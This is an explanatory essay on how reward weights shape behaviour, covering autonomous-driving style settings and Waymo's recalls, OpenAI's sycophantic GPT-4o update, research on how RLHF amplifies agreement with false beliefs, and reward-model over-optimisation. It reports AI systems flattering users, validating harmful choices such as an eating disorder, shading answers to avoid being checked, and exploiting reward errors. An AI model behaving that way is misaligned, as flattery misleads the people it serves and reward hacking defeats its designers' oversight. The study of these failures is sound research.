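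Separating style from safety in this way works only if a more aggressive style doesn't make crashes more likely. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that it doesn't have to. In this system, a setting from 0 to 1 controls how far a car moves towards the style of another driving program. With the most assertive style at full strength, the car accelerated and braked much harder than a human driver, but its score for avoiding collisions rose slightly, from 98.8 to 99.5 out of 100. The best overall result for a single style came at 0.75. The system also generates 16 possible paths and picks the one with the best predicted score, which probably filters out many dangerous ones.

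Other settings affect safety margins more directly. People who watched clips from *Drive My Way* (2026) saw higher speeds and shorter following distances when the car was told to drive aggressively. The setting also affects the driver in front, who cannot change it.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained one policy to drive every moving car in a simulated Estonian city. They gave each car its own crash weight, drawn at random between 0 and 1, so that the policy would learn from varied traffic. At least one car had a weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% expected if cars met at random. The other car's weight made little difference, so a high weight gave a car little protection from one with a low weight.

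In the same experiment, changing a weight sometimes had a large effect and sometimes had none. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the edge of the road did so often, but raising the weight above 0.25 changed nothing. The indifference point also doesn't predict how well a trained car will drive. At the highest crash weight, a collision at 36 km/h subtracts 2 points, as much as the car earns for reaching eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. By the test of Knox and colleagues, a crash every 40 seconds would be acceptable under that reward. Yet with the weights at their maximum, the policy had no collisions in 63 staged encounters between cars on course to hit each other.

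Designers who train a car on many reward weights at once no longer set each weight, but they still have to choose the range from which to draw it, as *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out.

### Waymo's caution and assertiveness

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has made its cars drive more assertively on public roads. They used to be known for extreme politeness. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He described trade-offs but gave no weights, so nobody outside the company can calculate an indifference point for Waymo as Knox and colleagues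 did for published rewards.

Everyone Bindley interviewed about the new style seems to want Waymos to move, so they agree in direction if the baseline is a parked car, but they differ over how boldly the cars should drive. A regular passenger who had once sat for minutes behind a double-parked car was now happy to ride downtown, though some gaps felt very tight. A pedestrian preferred the older, stricter cars after one began accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front. Another resident disliked waiting behind a Waymo at an empty intersection but didn't fully trust it to judge when a rolling stop was safe. If the baseline is instead how the cars drove before the change, the passenger and the pedestrian disagree in direction.

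Ludwick's example was a delivery truck blocking the lane. The rules against crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic conflict there, so the car has to break one, and Waymo's cars now cross the line to get past, as a person would. But a car that breaks some rules will sometimes break one it should have followed. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* describes a California law, due to take effect in July 2026, that makes operating companies responsible for such violations.

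Regulators have treated some rules as limits that no gain in traffic flow can outweigh. The clearest example is the ban on passing a school bus while its red lights are flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software update that it said it had finished installing in November. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the fix. The agency has not yet established the causes. A car that stops and then sets off too early may be giving too little weight to waiting, but it may also have misread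 the bus, which changing a weight wouldn't fix.

The same month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding back traffic. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries.

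Waymo (2026) calculates that its cars prevented crash injuries to at least 841 people over 270 million miles. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't address the regulators' complaint. A crash rate averages over every kind of mile, so a car can be safer than human drivers overall and still be too bold around school buses and road works.

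## The ChatGPT update that made the model flatter its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and within two days the company could see that something was wrong. The new version was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear, by praising them or by agreeing with things that were false. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness for a user who had asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder.

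People want some warmth from a chatbot, and they want it to agree with them when they are right. If the baseline is a chatbot with a completely flat tone, OpenAI and nearly all its users want to move in the same direction, so the complaints about the update were about degree. But compared with having no chatbot at all, the answer would have left a person who really had an eating disorder worse off.

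### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. As with the driving rewards, the behaviour depends on how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not say how much each signal counted.

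Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions. A small group of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discourage it. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later admitted was the wrong decision.

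The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this error. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it largely measured the same kind of approval that the new training signal rewarded. If training gives approval too much weight, the model will probably look better on a test that measures approval.

On the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

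### How a small change of weight switches the answer

Suppose ChatGPT can give a frank answer or a flattering one. For illustration, suppose the frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on user approval, and the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of w, the totals are 1.0 + 0.2w and 0.6 + 0.8w. They are equal when 0.4 = 0.6w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds two thirds.

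How abruptly the model's behaviour changes at that point depends on the KL penalty. The last two columns of the table give the share of flattering answers under a light penalty (β = 0.02) and a heavier one (β = 0.2), for a model that initially gave each kind of answer half the time.

| Weight on approval | Frank total | Flattering total | Flattering share, light penalty | Flattering share, heavier penalty |
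|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 12% | 45% |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 1.16 | 73% | 52% |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.24 | 98% | 60% |

With the light penalty, raising the weight on approval from 0.6 to 0.7 turns a mostly frank model into a mostly flattering one. The flattering answer also scores higher, by 0.99 to 0.97, if the weight on approval stays at 0.6 and the weight on the main signal falls from 1 to 0.85.

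The example also shows how changes that are harmless on their own can add up. Suppose a designer adds three new signals, each with a weight of 0.25 and each scoring the two answers the same way approval does. Adding one or two of them leaves the frank answer ahead, so a designer who tested each signal separately would find nothing wrong. Adding all three brings their combined weight to 0.75, and the flattering answer wins.

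### When human raters favour agreement

The example assumes that flattering answers win more approval. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this is true and how it then affects the model during training in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that OpenAI had used on GPT-2. They study questions in which the user reveals a false belief, and sort the answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

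Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let A be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, where r is the reward and β the weight of the KL penalty, and let C be the same average over the correcting answers. If training finds the best policy for its objective, the share of agreeing answers changes by

p(1 − p)(A − C) / (pA + (1 − p)C).

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when A is larger than C. Because of the factor p(1 − p), training has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs. In the example above, with the light penalty and an approval weight of 0.7, A is about 2.7 times C. A model that starts at 50% agreement rises to 73%, while one that starts at 1% rises only to about 2.7%.

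When the KL penalty is heavy, the comparison of A and C depends on whether agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average. When the penalty is light, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can dominate A and reverse the result. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar theorem for best-of-N selection, in which a system writes N answers and shows the one with the highest reward.

They then trace the reward back to the raters. Developers usually fit a reward model to pairwise choices by assuming that the difference between two answers' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Under that assumption, the reward model favours agreement on average exactly when the log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one average above zero across all such pairs. Agreeing answers can win most pairs and still get lower rewards on average. Suppose 60% of raters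 prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth. The log-odds are about 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth, so the average is slightly negative. If the assumption holds only roughly, the raters' bias still carries over to the reward when that bias is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

To see how common such rewards are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the correcting answers scored higher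 on most questions, a developer who looked only at the average over all questions could easily miss the minority where agreement scored higher.

Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. They didn't test this, but people who press the thumbs buttons in ChatGPT are judging answers to their own questions.

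The proposed correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is β × ln(A/C), or zero if A is no larger than C. In the example it is 0.02, which is exactly the flattering answer's lead (1.16 to 1.14). This penalty returns agreement to its level before training but doesn't lower it further. The correction requires a detector that can tell when an answer endorses the user's belief, which is hard when the answer does so only by omission. The experiments didn't include the penalty.

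### Flattery without any reward for agreement

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents an economic model in which flattery arises even though nothing rewards agreement itself. A company advertises how precise its AI is, and a user asks about a topic on which the AI may be less precise than advertised. The company wants her to think that the advertised precision applies to this topic too. It decides during training how the AI turns its own estimate into an answer, and can't choose each answer as the question arrives.

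In this model, an answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's existing belief than the AI's own estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away. If the user expects 10 and the AI's best estimate is 20, an answer of 16 is sycophantic and an answer of 24 is exaggerated. Both answers differ from the user's belief in the right direction but to the wrong degree.

Cheng and Reshidi find that when users check every answer equally often, a company that wants its AI to look reliable does best to have it exaggerate its departures from users' beliefs rather than confirm those beliefs. A precise source relies more on its own evidence and less on what people already believed, so its answers depart further from those beliefs, and a less precise AI has to exaggerate to resemble it. In their numerical example, the advertised AI would put a weight of 0.97 on its evidence, while the actual one puts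 0.3. If users never check, the best policy multiplies every departure from the user's belief by √(0.97 / 0.3), or about 1.8. The factor falls to 1.19 if they check a quarter of the answers, and it is still 1.06 if they check all of them.

The AI flatters users when they check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. A check tends to hurt a less precise AI even when it answers honestly, because its estimates are further from the truth, so the company gains from answers that users rarely check. In the same example, if the chance of a check rises from zero for an answer the user expected to 25% for a very surprising one, the best policy is to shift the answer towards the user's belief for about 85% of the AI's estimates and exaggerate the rest. No pattern of checking makes honest answers the best policy. When the advertised precision is higher, a check reveals more and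 the range of sycophantic answers can be wider.

Cheng and Reshidi offer this as an addition to the usual explanations, but they have no data to test it. For the April update, raters' approval is the more convincing cause. OpenAI had just added an approval signal, and the flattery began with the update and stopped when OpenAI reversed it. Users' checking habits are unlikely to have changed much in those few days. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the approval signal.

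In a measurement by Anthropic that Willison quotes, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These differences don't clearly favour the economic account, which ties flattery to how precise the AI is on each topic. Shapira and colleagues' formula also implies differences between topics, because training has more room to shift a model that is unsure than one that nearly always corrects the user. Anthropic's classifier also counted excessive praise, which the economic model leaves out.

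### Less flattery, but also less correct agreement

Another way to reduce flattery is to change the model's internal activity while it writes. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tried this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Buchan recorded the activity just before the model agreed or disagreed with a user, and averaged the recordings for each case. Adding the difference between the two averages to the model's activity pushed it towards disagreeing.

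He tested 25 topics from both sides. For instance, one user said cats were better than dogs and another said the reverse. The model agreed with both, which shows that it was following the user and had no stable view. On seven topics of this kind, it agreed 93% of the time, and the intervention cut that agreement by 89%. But the intervention also cut agreement with plainly correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% or 20% depending on the comparison. A test using only the false statements would have missed this, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

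The intervention did reduce flattery far more than correct agreement, so a designer could apply it more weakly and lose less correct agreement. At half strength, agreement on the seven topics had fallen to 33%, while agreement with correct statements was still 78%. Buchan also found that the model's internal activity differed between the two kinds of agreement, but that his intervention acted equally on both. He doesn't rule out that more refined methods could separate them. His result comes from one small model and one simple technique, but it shows why Shapira and colleagues penalize only agreement with false beliefs, because a penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from telling people when they are right.

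### From too warm to too cold

GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and flattered users less. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports OpenAI's own figures, which show the share of flattering answers in targeted tests falling from 14.5% to under 6%. In early real-world use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

Many users found GPT-5 cold. On August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). A week later, the company made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases such as "good question" and "great start". OpenAI's internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, however, had no objection to the colder tone and opposed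 making chatbots friendlier than their tasks required.

In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) announced a default that was warmer again, along with preset styles such as "Professional" and "Candid". The next version, GPT-5.2, drew new complaints about its tone. On December 19, OpenAI added settings that let users choose more, less or the default amount of warmth and enthusiasm, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational on January 22, 2026, and its tone "more measured and grounded" on February 10. On February 13, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

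### Letting users choose the degree

The trouble arose partly because OpenAI kept looking for one level of warmth to suit everybody. It had already conceded in its first statement on the April update that a single default couldn't capture the preferences of 500 million weekly users. Suppose half of them prefer a warmth of 2 and half prefer 8, and each user's loss is the square of the distance between the actual level and the one they prefer, as in the reminder model. The best single default is 5, which gives every user a loss of 9. A setting that lets users choose 2, 5 or 8 reduces the loss to zero for everyone who uses it to pick their preferred level.

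People who never change the setting still get the default. If only one user in ten changes it, the average loss falls from 9 to 8.1. Ten months after the launch, Komando (2026) wrote in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that most people had never opened these settings, though this is an advice column, not a survey.

The settings also control tone. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* explains that choosing less warmth gives an equally long and complete answer in more neutral language, and none of the settings it lists governs how readily ChatGPT accepts a user's claims. There is good reason to keep tone and agreement separate, because a model that has learned to give warm but frank answers can satisfy people who want warmth without misleading them. If the earlier example included such an answer, scoring 0.9 on the main signal and 0.55 on approval, it would beat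 the blunt answer once the weight on approval passed about 0.29, and the flattering answer would overtake it only at a weight of 1.2.

Later tests suggest that chatbots still back down too easily on facts, although results vary with the model and the kind of pressure. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed 15 models' correct answers about the climate. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. In Illingworth's own 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one of the three backed down. *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (TWiT, 2026) covers another study, in which models first rejected an obvious falsehood but accepted it after the user insisted several times. The university that conducted the study notes that companies have since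 made substantial changes.

OpenAI could also let users set how much the model agrees with them, but that would give the decision to the people whose approval misled the company in April. Users in the A/B test liked the flattering model, and someone who wants praise for going hungry would presumably turn agreement up. For now OpenAI sets that weight itself, much as the adjustable self-driving system lets passengers choose a driving style but not the collision penalty. A user setting would also give no control to other people affected by the model's answers. If someone asks ChatGPT whether their partner is being unreasonable, a flattering yes may please them, but the advice also affects the partner.

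## How hard to optimise a learned reward

The flattery in ChatGPT followed a change in what OpenAI rewarded. A designer who keeps the reward unchanged still has to decide how hard to optimise it, which is also a choice of degree. Training a language model to raise a reward model's scores usually improves its answers at first. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

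### A large model in place of human raters

To measure over-optimisation, researchers have to score answers at many stages of training, and human raters are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a large reward model and treated its score as the true reward. This model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores, which served as proxy rewards, and measured how the true reward changed.

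They used both best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, and reinforcement learning. For both, they measured the distance d from the starting model as the square root of the KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty charges for. With best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Counting the true reward R from zero at the starting model, they found

R = d(a − b × d) for best-of-n, and

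R = d(a − b × ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here a sets how fast the true reward rises, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The table gives its values for a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Answers to choose from | True reward |
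|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | −1.25 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and returns to its starting value at d = a/b = 4. Apart from scale, this is the affected parties' curve from the reminder model, where the break-even point is also twice the best level. Stopping early sacrifices little of the possible gain in this example, since choosing from six answers already achieves three quarters of it.

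The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(a/b), which is always about 2.7 times as far. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, those distances are 2.7 and 7.4. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise.

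### What the KL penalty and the reward model's size change

In the 2022 experiment, the KL penalty, which designers often treat as protection against a faulty reward, worked like stopping training early. A larger penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but the true reward at any distance was the same as without a penalty. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at each distance, so a designer who watched only the proxy would have believed the penalty was producing a better model. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their other training settings.

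Choosing the weight may generally mean choosing where to stop on a curve that the weight can't raise. If the learned reward is right in direction, some weight is best, but designers can't read it off a graph without knowing the true reward.

A larger reward model raises the curve, because b falls steadily as the model grows. Suppose b halves in the example, from 0.25 to 0.125, and a stays the same. The peak then doubles in height to 2 and moves from d = 2 to d = 4, the distance at which the first reward model's gain had fallen back to zero.

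More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Designers can also collect new labels and retrain the reward model as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k such rounds would add b × d × ln k to the true reward. At the break-even distance of 7.4 in the second example, four rounds would give a gain of 5.1 instead of zero. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes each round starts with a curve as good as the first.

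### Why the true reward turns down

Random errors in the reward model aren't enough to explain the decline. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed, then the average true reward keeps rising with the proxy reward. The noise only makes the gain in true reward smaller than the gain in proxy reward. Gao and colleagues suspect that the reward model fails on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length even when the extra text adds nothing.

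Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation for environments whose states and actions can all be listed. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. Each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side of the solid, then along that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

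Suppose the proxy reward rises fastest to the north and the true reward rises fastest at 60 degrees east of north. Each step north adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. Then the policy meets a wall that runs from southeast to northwest, and it can gain more proxy reward only by following the wall northwest. Each step northwest adds 0.71 to the proxy but subtracts 0.26 from the true reward, because northwest is 105 degrees from the direction in which the true reward rises fastest. If that direction had been 30 degrees east of north, each step northwest would have added 0.26 to the true reward.

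The same geometry gives a stopping rule. The designer first states the largest angle θ that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Training continues only while each step adds at least sin θ to the proxy, where 1 is the most a step could add. A step at angle φ to the proxy's direction could be up to φ + θ away from the true reward's direction, and it can lower the true reward once that sum exceeds 90 degrees. With θ at 60 degrees, the minimum is 0.87, so training stops at the wall, where the gain per step falls from 1 to 0.71. With θ at 30 degrees, the minimum is 0.5, so training continues past the wall.

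This rule is cautious because it guards against a decline in any possible true reward within the angle θ. If the true reward had pointed 60 degrees west of north, each step along the wall would have added 0.97 to it, and stopping would have forgone that gain. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. That is a large loss, since the true reward declined in fewer than a fifth of the runs without the rule, and they recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential. The rule also prevents declines only if the designer's θ is large enough, and the exact calculation is impractical for anything as large as a language model.

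### When errors have a heavy tail

A KL penalty is useful if a model has to move far from its starting point to exploit errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a model can exploit these errors without moving far if they are heavy-tailed. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. The trained model can then behave like the starting model almost all the time, occasionally produce an output with an enormous error in its favour, and get a high average proxy reward.

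The table shows such a policy, which produces outputs with an error above t in a fraction 10/t of cases. This raises the average proxy reward by about 10 or more in every row. The starting model produces such outputs with probability 1/t³ if the error has the heavy tail and e^(−t) if it has the light tail.

| Error size t | Share of outputs | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail | Rényi divergence of order 2, heavy tail |
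|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 | 16.1 |

With a heavy tail, rarer and larger errors require less and less KL divergence, so no penalty weight, however high, stops this policy from scoring well. In the last row, the policy behaves like the starting model 99.99% of the time, so the true reward barely changes. With a light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering the penalty weight raises the true reward without limit, so over-optimisation would not occur.

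The proof shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence is more likely to grow in ordinary training. They are more worried about designers who adjust the weight of the KL penalty to hold the divergence at a target, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using random strings and text from a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that produced the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

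Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depended on the true reward. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large random errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors. Selecting hard enough for high scores then brings the true reward back to average. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

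A designer can rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward, but this can distort the objective. If a trading program's reward caps the losses it counts, a ruinous loss is penalised no more than a loss at the cap. Another option is to replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a related measure that penalises making very rare outputs common more heavily. The last column of the table uses this measure, and the values in that column rise as the errors become more extreme. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) tested this option with strings built to exploit a reward model. Under a KL penalty, a separate score standing in for the true reward rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the score typically rose and levelled off.

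### Choosing where to stop

For best-of-n on questions with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for the stopping point. Suppose right answers get higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With few candidates, a right answer usually wins. With many, the best score increasingly belongs to a wrong answer from the far end of its range. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the turning point is at roughly

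n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

When the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, n is about 260. If the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1.3, n is about 7. A designer who slightly misjudged the spread could be wrong about n by a factor of more than 30.

How hard a learned reward can safely be optimised also depends on how much data it was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-n could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation, though a plain logarithm did almost as well. In their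 theory, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. They recommend letting the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which for best-of-n means that ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many candidates.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use real human ratings to forecast the curve before any optimisation. They estimate two coefficients, A and B, from proxy scores and several people's ratings of each item in a small sample. The predicted gain is A × d + B × d², the same shape as the 2022 curve for best-of-n. In a test on summaries, with one rater's scores as the proxy for the other raters' scores, the gain at a KL divergence of 0.10 averaged 0.215. The forecast missed by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 without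 the second term. But Choi and colleagues vouch for their forecasts only up to that divergence, and even choosing the better of two answers usually goes further, to about 0.19. A designer can therefore use the method to judge whether slight optimisation is worthwhile, but not to find where the gain peaks.

A designer can trust the reward less where it is uncertain, instead of stopping at one distance for everything. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward for an action when several learned estimates of its value disagree or when annotators disagree about it. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds, and safety violations stayed near zero with 10% to 30% noise added to the annotations. Singha simulated the annotators and didn't test language models. The method also relies on errors being largest where there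 is disagreement. If all raters enjoy flattery, they won't disagree about it, so the discount won't correct that error.

A simpler hedge is to pick at random among the candidates, favouring those with higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this with 75 candidates at a time on models that control robots. The randomness helped modestly, but no single amount was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

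### The 2022 curves on newer models

Later work supports the rise and fall more firmly than the formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences standing in for the true reward, the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

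Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained newer language models to write stories. Smaller models judged which of two stories was better, and a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes stood in for the true reward. Larger judges again gave better results. Lowering the weight that keeps the language model near its starting point from 0.1 to 0.002 raised its peak rating by the 32-billion-parameter judge from 357 to 1,122, on a scale like the one used for chess players. The lowest weight tested was the best, so in this case the usual mistake would have been to optimise too little.

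Other results are harder to reconcile with the 2022 findings. With judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, an 8-billion-parameter language model peaked after about 130 training steps and a 4-billion-parameter one after about 320. Gao and colleagues had found that the language model's size hardly affected the peak, but they measured KL divergence instead of steps, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. The reasoning judges were also more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once, yet they produced a lower peak in seven of eight comparisons. A designer therefore can't tell from a reward model's accuracy alone how much optimisation it will bear.

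Raychev and colleagues did not fit a curve to the KL divergence, and they still used a model's ratings as the true reward. At the peak of one run, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, yet the large judge model still rated them highly. Gao and colleagues had warned that their own design leaves out any gap between the model standing in for people and what people want. If readers would tire of that opening line before the judge's ratings fell, the best place to stop was before the measured peak.

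## Preference labels that say which answer is better but not by how much

The reward models that Gao and colleagues studied learned from comparisons, in which a rater or a larger model picks the better of two answers. A comparison doesn't record how much better that answer is. Researchers call this ordinal feedback, and they use the term cardinal feedback for labels that also give the size of the difference.

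RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains that developers use preferences when no answer is simply correct, such as when judging which of two poems is better. The usual format has only two options, so it discards ties and cannot distinguish "slightly better" from "better", as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons are equally coarse.

### Two small wins against one medical error

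*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two models on three prompts. On one, model A avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes, an improvement worth 100. Model B is slightly better on the other two, by 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better overall by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6.

Their theorem generalises the example. No algorithm can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of candidate models if its data show only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, however many comparisons it has.

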